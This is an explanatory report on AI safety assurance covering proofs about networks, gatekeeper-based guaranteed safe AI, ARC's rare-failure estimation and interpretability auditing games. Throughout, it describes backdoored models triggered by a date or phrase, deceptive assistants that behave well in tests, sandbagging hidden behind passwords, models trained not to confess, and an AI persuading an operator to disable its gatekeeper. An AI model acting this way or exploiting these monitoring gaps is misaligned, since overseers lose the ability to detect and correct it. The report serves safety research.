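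| Proof | Arithmetic operations, roughly | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simple sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also lump together the small numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding bounds | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Approximate two parts of the network and bound the error crudely | 4 million | 0.0003% |

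All five proofs are about the same 151 networks, and the figures are averages across those networks. The shorter proofs guarantee less because they assume the worst about whatever they do not calculate, and shorter proofs also generally guaranteed less across 102 proof strategies. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was tighter for networks that fitted the explanation more closely.

Even the best of these results is an average-case claim. A network that is 99.92% accurate gets about 13,000 of the 17 million inputs wrong, and an adversary who can choose the input needs only one of them.

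### Why small errors add up to a useless bound

An explanation of a network always leaves something out. In an experiment, researchers can replace the leftover part with its average value and see whether the network still works, but in a proof they have to assume it takes whatever values would do the most damage.

Gross and colleagues ran into this problem when they approximated three of the matrices (grids of weights) that together determine attention. Each approximation was close, but they could not explain how the three errors combined, so the proof had to allow for the worst combination. The resulting error term was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee useless.

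For example, suppose 100 parts of a network are each off by up to 0.01. If every error points the same way, the total error can reach 1, but if the errors are unrelated, it is typically about 0.1. The gap gets much worse with depth. In the tiny network above, ignoring the connection between A and B doubled the bound. If the same thing happened at each of 30 layers, the final bound would be about a billion times too loose.

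More effort may not fix this. Gross and colleagues suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why their errors don't reinforce one another. The networks they studied had a single layer and lacked the components that hold most of a large model's weights. Several of the team later extended the approach to a small network that has such a component and does clock arithmetic, but it is still far simpler than a chatbot.

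They suggested settling for guarantees about the typical case. The Alignment Research Center, which funded the project, also considers proof too strict a standard for large networks. It works on heuristic estimates, which can be revised when someone points out structure the estimates left out.

### Proving something about the system instead

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed a family of methods that need not involve a proof about a large network's weights. Their 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They argue that tests cannot give enough confidence in very capable systems, and point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before users got round its restrictions within a day. Their alternative has three components:

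- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a guarantee, which others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

The proposal is less absolute than its name suggests, because the guarantee can be either a proof that covers all inputs or an upper limit on the probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues even accept an estimate of that limit, if it converges on the correct value as computing power increases.

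In an invented example, an AI system controls the pump that drains a water tank, and it keeps the pump off as much as possible to save electricity. The operator wants to be sure the tank never overflows.

The world model has a few assumptions. Water flowing in raises the level by at most 0.3 metres a minute. The pump takes two minutes to start, and then removes 0.5 metres a minute. The gauge is accurate to within 0.1 metres. The specification is that the level never exceeds 10 metres.

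Between the AI and the pump sits a very simple program, the gatekeeper. It lets the AI keep the pump off only while the gauge reads 9 metres or less, and otherwise orders the pump on. If the tank starts at 9 metres or below, the proof goes as follows:

1. Whenever the gatekeeper allows "off", the true level is at most 9.1 metres.
2. One minute later, it is at most 9.4 metres.
3. If the gatekeeper now orders the pump on, the level can rise for two more minutes, to at most 10 metres.
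4. Once the pump is running, the level falls by at least 0.2 metres a minute.

The proof doesn't depend on the AI, so it would hold even if the AI had a trillion weights and were trying to flood the building. The operator could replace the AI with a new model every few months without redoing the proof, whereas test results apply only to the model tested.

However, the proof depends on its assumptions. In a storm that raises the level by 0.4 metres a minute, the same steps lead to 10.3 metres. If 30 years of records show no such storm, the rule of three excludes only a rate above about one year in ten, so the theorem rests on ordinary statistics. The specification also covers only overflow, so the proof would still hold if the AI ran the pump until the tank was dry and damaged the equipment.

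### Is the world model good enough?

Critics object that a proof applies to symbols, not to the physical world. NASA's engineers formally checked software for the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars, but this proved nothing about the Martian atmosphere or the rover's hardware. The critics add that the AI risks people worry about most involve human bodies and minds, which nobody can model in enough detail for such proofs.

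Arguments about what can be proved usually center on DNA. The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed that machines that synthesize DNA should have to prove that each sequence is safe for people. Hatfield-Dodds said this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since biologists do not know what much of the RNA in the human body does.

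Supporters reply that a world model can be cautious without being exact. The tank's operator could assume an inflow of up to 0.4 metres a minute and lower the gatekeeper's threshold to 8.7 metres. This would handle the storm without a rainfall forecast, though the pump would run more often. Similarly, a checker could reject any virus unless it can show that none of the virus's proteins would let the virus into a human cell. This wouldn't require predicting the course of an illness, but it would also block some useful gene therapies.

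This reply works for the tank but only partly for the virus. Biologists would need reliable limits on how every viral protein interacts with every protein on the surface of human cells, and supporters admit that this is not yet possible. The rule would also miss a sequence that makes a harmless bacterium produce a toxin. A cautious model helps only if someone has listed the ways harm can occur, which was also the weak point in aviation's hazard analyses.

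### Is the difficulty only moved?

Hatfield-Dodds raised a more general objection, that the three components had not solved the problem but "just moved it around a bit". A developer who has a proof must still convince people that the world model matches the world and that the verifier is sound. Hatfield-Dodds would rather the developer spent the time on threat modelling, which means directly examining what could go wrong and why it would or would not be a problem.

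Supporters have replied in print that every safety argument depends on assumptions about the world, and that this approach at least makes them explicit, so outsiders can inspect them. They also recommend monitoring the system in use and switching to a safe backup if the measurements don't match the model. In the tank example, a sensor on the inlet pipe could warn of an inflow above 0.3 metres a minute.

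The value of this approach depends on whether the world model is easier to check than the network. A hydrologist can read the tank model's assumptions in a minute and dispute any of them, which is much easier than judging whether a network with billions of weights is safe. For a system that talks to people, the world model would need to describe how they respond, which may be harder than the original problem. Supporters concede this about chatbots, because nobody can formally specify safe conversation, and recommend the approach for closed domains such as electricity grids and supply chains.

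That concession matters because Dalrymple and colleagues partly justify their proposal by the danger from AI systems more intelligent than people. Such a system would be useful largely because it could act in many settings, and some of its harmful options would be ones that nobody had modelled. The proof assumes that the tank's AI can affect the world only by choosing "on" or "off" each minute. If the AI could also send messages, it might persuade the operator to disable the gatekeeper.

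Requiring guarantees also makes AI systems less useful. Hatfield-Dodds expects that explicit, verifiable software will not outperform machine learning at what it does best, so companies will keep deploying systems that lack guarantees. Limiting an AI to actions that a gatekeeper can check also makes it less useful, except where the actions are as simple as switching a pump.

### What happened to the UK's programme

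The largest public attempt to build such systems is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which began in 2024 under Dalrymple's direction. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, which ARIA hoped would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers. In April 2025, nine teams were to develop quantitative guarantees for particular applications (University of Oxford, *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025).

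In November 2025 ARIA cancelled an £18 million competition to develop the machine-learning part of the system. Dalrymple wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that commercial models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have the necessary skills anyway. More likely than not, the agency would not have found a suitable team.

Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, reported in *Safeguarded AI*, its revised plan of May 2026, that the £18 million had gone to open-source tools that AI agents can use to write models, specifications and proofs. She also judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

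The revised plan also allows for the possibility that nobody can write explicit proofs about neural networks in control systems, such as a proof that a network running a power grid keeps it stable. Ammann proposes instead to use certificates, functions that assign a number to every state of the system. If the number always falls while the system is outside its safe region, the system must eventually return to that region. For the water tank, the water level can serve as the certificate, because it falls by at least 0.2 metres a minute once the pump is running. For a power grid, engineers could train a second network to act as the certificate, and a small program would then check it. The check still has to cover every state, so it may run into the same limits as bound propagation when either network is large.

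There is little finished work to judge so far. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists more than 20 theory projects, many in abstract mathematics, and in May 2026 Ammann still described the toolkit as something to be delivered. The programme ends in late 2027. ARIA's *Funding opportunities* announces the programme's £20 million cybersecurity call, which is meant to pay three to six teams to build products. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, a separate team will attack the products with AI tools, and the next deadline for proposals is 31 October 2026.

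These changes are sensible, but the programme now mostly uses AI to prove things about ordinary software, where proofs already had a good record, as with the seL4 kernel. It has moved away from trying to show that society can deploy powerful AI under a guarantee. According to Storyboard18's *World running out of time for AI safety* (2026), Dalrymple told The Guardian in January 2026 that a complete guarantee of reliability may not arrive in time, and that controlling and mitigating the harm was the most realistic course.

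### Decisions that a guarantee could settle now

A proof can largely settle whether to use a small network that takes a few measurements and must obey a precise rule, such as a collision-avoidance network. Engineers still have to justify the rule and the range of conditions it covers.

Some decisions about deploying much larger models can rest on a gatekeeper, provided that every action passes through it and a person can write down what counts as harm. A water company could then let an untrusted model run the pump. A software company could accept code from an AI if a proof checker approved it and people had read the specification. In both cases the guarantee covers only the harms that someone specified, but it still holds if the model changes.

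For a public chatbot, a proof could at most support one claim in a larger safety case. In 2025, Dalrymple suggested a verified firewall as a first demonstration for ARIA's tools. A developer might use one to argue that a model under test cannot reach the internet through a particular connection, but the firewall would not stop the model from telling its users how to make a toxic gas.

No gatekeeper can settle whether to publish a model's weights, because anyone who downloads them can run the model without it.

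## Can the risk of a rare failure be estimated without a proof?

A proof about a large network has to assume that small errors combine in the worst possible way, which usually makes its guarantee useless. Testing avoids that problem but reveals little about failures so rare that the tests are unlikely to include one. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) want instead to estimate from a network's weights how often it will fail, even if nobody has ever seen it fail.

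### The digits of π

Mathematicians already reason this way informally. Nobody has proved that 0 makes up a tenth of the digits of π in the long run, but a tenth is the sensible estimate, because there are ten digits and no known reason for any of them to appear more often than the others. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* uses this example to explain heuristic estimates, which are made by assuming that there is no hidden structure until someone points some out.

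A heuristic estimate includes the interactions between a network's parts that someone has found and treats the rest as random, while a proof must allow for every possible interaction. ARC made such estimates for the small network that picks the largest of four numbers, and they were much closer to the network's real accuracy than the proved guarantees were.

The same reasoning can estimate probabilities too small to measure by testing. In an example from the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, a catastrophe happens only if three conditions hold at once. Each holds for one input in a million, and they are independent, so the estimated probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring the conditions separately takes about 3 million samples, while observing the catastrophe itself would take about 10¹⁸.

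### Structure that nobody has pointed out

If the three conditions have a common cause, the true probability could be as high as one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. Anyone who finds the common cause can correct the figure, so a heuristic estimate can improve as people learn more about the network. But readers can't tell from the number alone how hard anyone looked for a common cause.

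The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives an example of how far off an estimate can be. A network computes a complicated yes-or-no function of its input, computes it again in a later layer, and checks whether the two answers match, which they always do. An estimator that models one layer at a time doesn't keep the information about how the first answer was computed, so it treats the two answers as independent coin flips and predicts a match half the time. If a failure required 20 such matches, the estimated risk would be about one in a million, even though the network fails every time.

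This matters more for neural networks than for π, because training can link parts of a network in ways that no one intended or noticed, whereas nobody arranged the digits of π. ARC acknowledges that treating a trained network as if its weights were random would give a "terrible estimate" of the network's chance of causing a catastrophe.

One way to judge whether the search for structure has gone far enough is to add up how much remains unexplained and how many bits the explanation itself takes, which ARC calls surprise accounting. Its example is a circuit with eight yes-or-no inputs, and so 256 possible combinations, that always outputs "true". Without an explanation, this is as surprising as 256 coins all landing heads, or 256 bits of surprise. One partial explanation is that the last step is an OR, which is true for three quarters of random inputs. This explanation adds 1 bit, because the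 step could have been an AND, but lowers the total to about 107. A full explanation is that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other, which takes 23 bits and leaves nothing unexplained.

ARC had built the circuit that way, so it knew there was nothing more to find. For a trained network, one would compare the total surprise with the amount of selection that training applied. If the surprise is no larger, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

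### An engineering assistant that must never fail once

In ARC's main scenario, an AI system suggests actions for engineering projects and must never suggest one that causes large-scale harm, such as building a doomsday device. The developer can use a reasonably good detector of such suggestions during training, but checking every suggestion after release would cost too much.

The usual remedy is adversarial training, which here means training the assistant on project descriptions that a red team has found to produce catastrophic suggestions. But the red team may miss some descriptions that users later find, and an assistant that intends harm may behave well whenever it suspects it is in training.

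In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) described a model that behaves normally until it concludes that the year is 2032. To trigger the failure, a red team would have to forge documents from 2032, and a capable model would probably spot the inconsistencies. Hilton proposes that the red team instead specify a distribution of documents, so that it doesn't have to produce a single convincing one. It could fill in details it cannot know, such as the president's name, at random. Some document in that distribution may fool the model.

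An estimator might then identify, for example, three neurons that each detect one detail and that would change the model's behaviour if they all fired together. It could estimate the probability of this without anyone finding a document that causes it, and the developer could train the model to lower that probability.

According to the Alignment Research Center, even a crude estimate might distinguish a well-meaning assistant from a deceptive one. A well-meaning assistant has almost no chance of designing a doomsday device by accident, whereas a deceptive one would occasionally mistake a test for a real opportunity to cause a catastrophe. This depends on the detector used to recognize catastrophic plans. If the detector is a weaker AI system with no chance of recognizing some such plan, a deceptive assistant that knows this can choose that plan and still look safe.

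### Experiments on small language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested whether such probabilities can be estimated in language models with one, two and four layers. As a stand-in for a catastrophe, they used the event that the model's top choice for the next token (a word or part of a word) was one particular token. The inputs were random strings of several kinds, such as Spanish words or fragments of computer code.

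They ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs to find the true token probabilities, then selected tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times, so ordinary sampling would usually miss these tokens.

The most successful methods used importance sampling, which means sampling inputs that are more likely to cause the event and then correcting for the oversampling. Suppose a model fails on 30% of messages that start with "copper" and on no others, and one message in a million starts that way. If a tester makes half of the test messages start with "copper", 15% of the tests will fail. Those messages are 500,000 times more common in the tests than in real use, so the tester divides 15% by 500,000 and gets the true failure rate, 3 in 10 million. One of Wu and Hilton's versions adjusted the probability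 of each token separately. The other changed whole inputs step by step, using a technique from automated jailbreaking.

They also tried extrapolating from the model's internal activity. Their main method for this splits the activity just before the output into two uncorrelated parts, then combines each input's first part with every other input's second part. About 65,000 runs produce 4.3 billion artificial combinations, and the method counts how many would make the model choose the target token.

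The table shows the average loss for each method. For a true probability p and an estimate q, the loss is p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, which is zero for a perfect estimate.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess, equivalent to ordinary sampling | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve fitted to the model's output scores | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Recombined internal activity | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
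| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, whole inputs | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

An estimate about 4 times too low or 11 times too high would give a loss of 1.48. A loss of 2.62 corresponds to an estimate about 5 times too low or 36 times too high. So even the best method was only moderately accurate. These scores also overstate how accurate all the methods would be for a developer, because Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities of other tokens, which a developer would not have.

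Importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the failure, so it is at least as hard as red-teaming, and training against its estimates amounts to adversarial training. It would miss the six-word trigger phrase unless its search found it. Wu and Hilton are still interested in internal methods because some probabilities are easy to estimate even when examples are impossible to find. For example, it is infeasible to find an input that gives a chosen output from a good cryptographic hash function, but treating the outputs as random makes it easy to estimate how often that output occurs.

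Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found weaknesses in both kinds of method. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no examples and returned an estimate of zero. Recombining two parts of the model's internal activity tended to overestimate the probability, because the parts were uncorrelated but not independent. Their own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. Nine steps with a 1 in 10 chance each, for example, give a combined chance of 1 in a billion. The method starts from typical internal activity, keeps the cases closest to producing the target token, varies them, and repeats.

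The new method was less biased and scored better on the one-layer and four-layer models when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, the older method could do better because it tended to overestimate. A developer worried about catastrophe would probably prefer a method that does so. But these were all small models choosing a single token, and a developer could block a dangerous token.

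### Estimating without running the network

ARC then turned to simpler networks to see whether a calculation from the weights could be more efficient than sampling. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) showed that it can when the network is wide and its weights are random. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a network in which every neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer.

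Take a single neuron that outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. If the input follows a standard bell curve, the average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Someone who tried 10,000 random inputs instead would typically be off by about 0.006. For a whole network the formula is no longer exact, so the method carries approximate statistics forward through the layers:

1. Start with the statistics of the inputs, which are known exactly.
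2. At each set of weights, calculate how the weights change those statistics.
3. At each layer of neurons, approximate the neurons' response with a polynomial and update the statistics again.
4. After the last layer, read off the average output.

The statistics are called cumulants. The simplest are the neurons' average activity and how much pairs of neurons vary together, and the higher ones measure how far the activity departs from a bell curve. Tracking more cumulants makes the method more accurate but takes more computation.

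Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a mean squared error of ε² on a network n neurons wide. Wu and colleagues proved that their best method takes time proportional to only n/ε² if the depth is fixed and ε is small enough. In experiments on networks 256 neurons wide, it was about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling when the network had two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times as efficient when it had four. With eight layers, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling.

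The method's advantage over sampling was larger for rare events. Wu and colleagues estimated the probability that a number inside a four-layer network exceeded a threshold, using about as many arithmetic operations as 5,695 samples would take. Sampling was worse than guessing zero for events rarer than 1 in 5,695. The new method's error was below 30% for events 100 times rarer, about 1 in 570,000. Comparing operation counts favours the method, which often took longer to run than sampling because its code had not been optimized.

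Unlike these networks, a frontier model is trained, has many more layers, and takes text and images as input instead of random numbers. A catastrophe would probably be a long series of actions, not one number exceeding a threshold. Training may be the hardest of these differences to deal with. The method works because activity in a wide random network stays close to a bell curve, so a few statistics describe it well. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, particular departures from the bell curve can matter much more in a trained network, and the estimator would need a way to identify which ones to track.

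### The matching sampling principle

ARC's broader conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that a mechanistic method can estimate anything people can estimate by running a network on random inputs, at least as well and with the same computing time. The method must be given a suitable explanation of the network's structure that is not much longer than the list of the network's weights.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but the idea is that an estimation method should not generalize from examples without a reason. Suppose a network outputs 1 on all of 100 random inputs, but the only known structural argument suggests an average of 0. Sampling would put the average near 1. A mechanistic estimator would include those 100 outputs in its estimate, but would not assume that other inputs behave the same way without an explanation.

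The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposes building the explanation of a network while the network is being trained. A second process would track each change to the weights and record structure as it appeared. If this took as much compute as the training itself, the total would double, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe. ARC proposes this because optimization can produce structure that is hidden in the final weights. As Hilton pointed out, there may be no efficient way to find a backdoor, such as one activated by a trigger phrase, by examining a finished network.

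Regulators could not check the proposal's explanation like a formal proof, because it could be as long as the network and impossible for a person to read, and ARC does not require that the estimator be able to check it. They would have to trust that the second process ran correctly on the real training run. In 2025 ARC reported substantial progress, though not a solution, for networks with two layers of weights in which training had adjusted only the second layer.

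### Extrapolating from the worst test results

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates the risk of rare failures from the model's behaviour alone. Each question has some probability of drawing a forbidden answer, and for most questions it is tiny. The method uses the highest probabilities in a small test to predict how high they will go when the model answers many more questions.

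Suppose a developer measures the probability of failure on each of 1,000 test questions. It exceeds 10⁻⁸ for 1 question in 10, 10⁻⁷ for 1 in 100, and 10⁻⁶ for 1 in 1,000. If the pattern continues, it will exceed 1% for 1 question in 10 million. The full trend implies about 2 failures per 100 million questions, or one every five days at 10 million questions a day. If the developer knew only that 1,000 tests had produced no failures, the rule of three would give a 95% upper bound of about 30,000 failures a day. But about two thirds of the failures predicted by the trend come from questions rarer than any in the test, so the estimate depends heavily on the pattern continuing.

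The experiments mostly measured the probability of revealing keywords, because the probability of a complete harmful answer was usually too small to work with. In every setting tested, the forecasts effectively predicted the frequency of behaviours that had not appeared in evaluation. Their accuracy depended heavily on the choice of curve. A log-normal curve, a common choice for skewed data, moderately underestimated the extremes and therefore severely underestimated how often the behaviours would occur.

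A developer could use this method on a large model today, since it needs only the probabilities of the model's outputs. However, like the rule of three, the forecast assumes that the questions in use come from the same mix as the test questions, so it can be wrong if users try to jailbreak the model or if the model recognizes tests. The method also needs warning signs that increase gradually, and a failure set off by a trigger phrase has no such signs.

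### ARC's prospects

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) seems to have published no numerical odds of success, but it thinks it is more likely to fail at finding estimation methods than at specifying a catastrophe worth estimating. ARC compares its result on random networks to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be extending that result to trained networks, which ARC expects to be much more difficult. It describes itself as "a long way" from training frontier models with these methods. Even so, Christiano's view that existing methods may fail is a reason to try.

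The main criticism is that even a perfect estimator gives only the probability of failure on a chosen distribution of inputs. Members of Hilton's audience asked why that probability should be very informative about an adversary's inputs, and how the distribution could include a trigger nobody had imagined. Hilton replied that adversarial training has the same problem, and that choosing a broad distribution is easier than finding an exact input. This is a fair argument that the method improves on red-teaming, but it doesn't support a worst-case guarantee. ARC accepts that a deceptive system might misbehave only on an input the red team could not produce, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle. It hopes to build whatever information the system has about its future inputs into the estimate, but how to do that is an unsolved problem.

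Another audience member objected that real threats would be interactive and much more complex than a single input. Hilton agreed that a practical method would have to follow a model through many steps, including any programs it ran, and called this "scarily ambitious".

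## What can interpretability add to an informal safety argument?

Researchers can learn something from a frontier model's internal activity, although nobody can yet prove much about such a model or calculate its failure rate from its weights. A developer could include these findings in a safety case alongside test results and monitoring records. How much the findings should count depends on how often interpretability tools are wrong. Researchers have started to measure this by hiding flaws in models and asking other people to find them.

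### A brain scan or one layer among several

The most ambitious hopes for interpretability come from Amodei's 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wants an "MRI for AI" that would probably find most of a model's serious problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power and weaknesses that allow jailbreaks. He argues that behaviour is a poor guide to deceit, and that questioning a model about it is like asking people whether they are terrorists. Anthropic aims for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027, and Amodei expects such scans to become a key part of how the company tests and deploys its most capable models.

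Neel Nanda used to think that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, and argued in 2025 that it is not. He thinks people who make Amodei's argument see the flaws in behavioural tests clearly but overlook equally serious ones in interpretability:

- Current tools miss part of what a network does, and the missing part may matter.
- Researchers have no answer key that would tell them whether an explanation is right.
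- Failing to find a deceptive mechanism says little, because nobody knows whether one must understand 90% of a model or 99.99% before its absence means anything.
- A capable model might learn to arrange its computation so that the tools cannot read it.

Nanda does not expect current lines of research, internal or behavioural, to produce safeguards with something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe from AI systems far more capable than people. He holds this view tentatively, partly because large numbers of AI researchers might find better methods. For less capable systems, he thinks internal evidence is worth having as one layer of defence. A probe is a simple formula that scores a network's internal activity for something such as deception. It takes very little compute to run, so a developer could run one on every answer and pass the high-scoring answers to a slower, more accurate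 monitor.

An inaccurate layer helps only if it catches some cases that the other layers miss. Suppose a monitor that reads a model's answers misses 20% of harmful ones, and a probe misses 50%. If their failures are independent, 10% of harmful answers get past both. If the probe catches only answers that the monitor also catches, 20% still get past.

Shah and colleagues are also cautious in Google DeepMind's published plan. They consider safety cases based on a model's internal processes more speculative than those based on inability or control. For example, they think identifying and monitoring a process that activates before a model deceives someone could support a strong safety case, but only after sufficient validation and significant progress in interpretability.

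### Hiding a flaw for others to find

To validate a detector, researchers need cases where they already know the answer. They create these cases by deliberately training a flaw into a model, which they then call a model organism. In an auditing game, a red team plants the flaw and a blue team tries to find it without knowing what it is.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an auditing game. Their red team trained a language model to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers, and to keep this objective hidden. Three of the four blue teams found the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). According to Shah and colleagues, success relied heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without that access failed. Amodei reports that some of the successful teams made good use of interpretability tools.

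The result is encouraging, but it does not show that internal tools would have been enough without the training data. An outside evaluator may not have that data, and would then be closer to the position of the team that failed. The game also included no sound model, so it could not measure how often a blue team would wrongly judge one to be flawed.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, also tested for false accusations. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during evaluation, which could lead a developer to release a dangerous model with too few safeguards. A red team of three or four people at the UK AI Security Institute prepared five models. Two of them sandbagged unless the prompt contained a hidden password, and the red team trained these two to imitate a weaker model so that their mistakes would look natural. It also gave two of the three models that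 didn't sandbag odd habits likely to arouse suspicion.

A blue team of similar size had the models' weights and 160 person-hours. It read transcripts, tried different prompts and used deception probes, but could not train the models. It then had another 80 person-hours in which it could train them. The table shows how likely the blue team thought each model was to be sandbagging.

| Model | What it really was | Before training was allowed | After training was allowed |
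|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many kinds of task | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Sound, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Sound, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Sound, a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

In the first 160 hours the team missed one of the two sandbaggers, Cedar, and accused all three sound models. It wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". With training allowed, it again missed one sandbagger and accused two sound models. Taylor and colleagues caution that results from one team and so few models cannot establish error rates. The team probably exaggerated its confidence, because it had to report at least 90% confidence on each sandbagger to win.

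To build the probes, the team told each model to play an honest or a dishonest character, recorded its internal activity as it made true or false statements, and fitted a formula that separated the two. The probes correctly flagged Cedar, whose deception scores were high across many tasks and more consistently so than any other model's. But double negatives also raised the scores, which made Baobab look suspicious. Maple's scores looked high only because the team had compared them with too small a set of ordinary conversations. Oak's probe did not work, which the team discovered when it told Oak to underperform and the scores did not rise. The team hardly used the probes because it could not tell whether they were detecting deception or something else.

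A developer with the same probe readings would face the same problem. The readings would have been useful evidence if the team had known how often such probes are wrong on models with strange but harmless behavior.

Training turned out to be the most useful method. The team trained each model on one correct answer to a test question and checked whether its score on the rest of the test jumped, as Cedar's did. The same method would have raised Oak's score on the hacking tasks by 35 percentage points, but the team ran out of time to try it. It also raised the scores of some models that weren't sandbagging, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use it for removal.

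### Fifty-six flawed models

People cannot replay an auditing game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI agent. They trained 56 models, covering 14 hidden behaviours such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation and quietly favouring Russia's interests. Each behaviour came in four versions, because the models learned it from either example conversations or documents describing it, and then went through one of two kinds of training not to confess.

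The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time using only ordinary conversation and 58% with the best set of tools, which did not involve looking inside the model. With these tools, another AI wrote the beginnings of many varied texts, and the target model continued them as plain text instead of replying as an assistant. This often brought out material from its training.

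Internal tools gave mixed results. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, they did worse on average than conversation alone. An agent looking for opposition to AI regulation found it in 1 of 16 runs by conversation and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to AI governance. But the agent found it in 15 of 16 runs with each of two tools that only prompt the model.

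The hardest models had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession. Across all tools, the agent succeeded on these models 22.2% of the time, and no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than about two points. Even with the best tool overall and ten guesses allowed, the agent failed 42% of the time.

The agent was not penalised for wrong guesses, so these figures do not include a false-alarm rate. One internal method, "honesty steering", clearly produced false alarms. It alters a model's internal activity to push it towards honest answers, and the altered models often confessed to faults they did not have. The agent followed up these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%.

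How much an audit adds to a safety case depends on how often it misses flaws and how often it reports flaws that don't exist. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has a hidden flaw, and its auditors catch half of such flaws but also report a flaw in one sound model in ten. If they find nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to about 6%, which is a modest reason to release the model. If they report a flaw, the chance rises to about 36%, which is a strong reason to delay release and investigate. If the auditors reported flaws in half of all sound models, the developer's estimate would stay at 10% whatever they found.

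Nanda similarly expects interpretability to be better at showing that a model is misaligned than at showing that it is not. Amodei calls interpretability the most likely source of "smoking gun" evidence of danger, which he thinks might just make a slowdown possible.

### Are planted flaws too easy to find?

These experiments are useful only if planted flaws resemble the ones that arise by accident. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) found that the way researchers plant a flaw strongly affects how easy it is to detect. They trained small language models to have one of three harmless quirks, such as bringing up submarines whenever the conversation turned to the military. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that each version showed its quirk about equally often, and then applied four tools that examine a model's internals.

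Each tool's success varied widely with the training method, and a method that made one quirk easy to find did not reliably make another easy to find. Researchers usually add a quirk in a separate step after a model's normal training. When Szablewski and colleagues instead mixed the quirk into the normal training, which is probably closer to how an accidental flaw would arise, it was often harder to detect. Quirks that a model learned from another model's outputs were generally much harder still to detect. The main models had only about a billion weights, so these effects may differ in size in larger models.

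Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, searched a model's answers to ordinary users for odd behaviour, then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Google's Gemma model misdescribed code that picks a random number, giving the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers changed two names in the code from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it gave the wrong range in only 1 of 30, so the original names had caused the error.

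They then gave a different AI system the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. In some trials, it could also use one of three internal tools that had worked on planted flaws. None of the tools improved its predictions for either of the two models studied. The result was the same when other companies' AI systems made the predictions, and when a strong model spent a night trying to improve how the tools were used.

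The tools' outputs usually included both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. One tool describes internal activity in plain English, and its descriptions included the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that made a difference. Planted flaws are probably easier to find because narrow training leaves behind ideas unrelated to the conversation, so an investigator can look for whatever seems out of place. That approach doesn't help when the cause is a misleading name in the prompt, because nothing is out of place.

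Karvonen and colleagues note that their test is only a proxy for the questions that matter, since anyone who can run a model can try the edit. They let the tools read internal activity but not change it. Tools that trace the network's computation step by step might do better.

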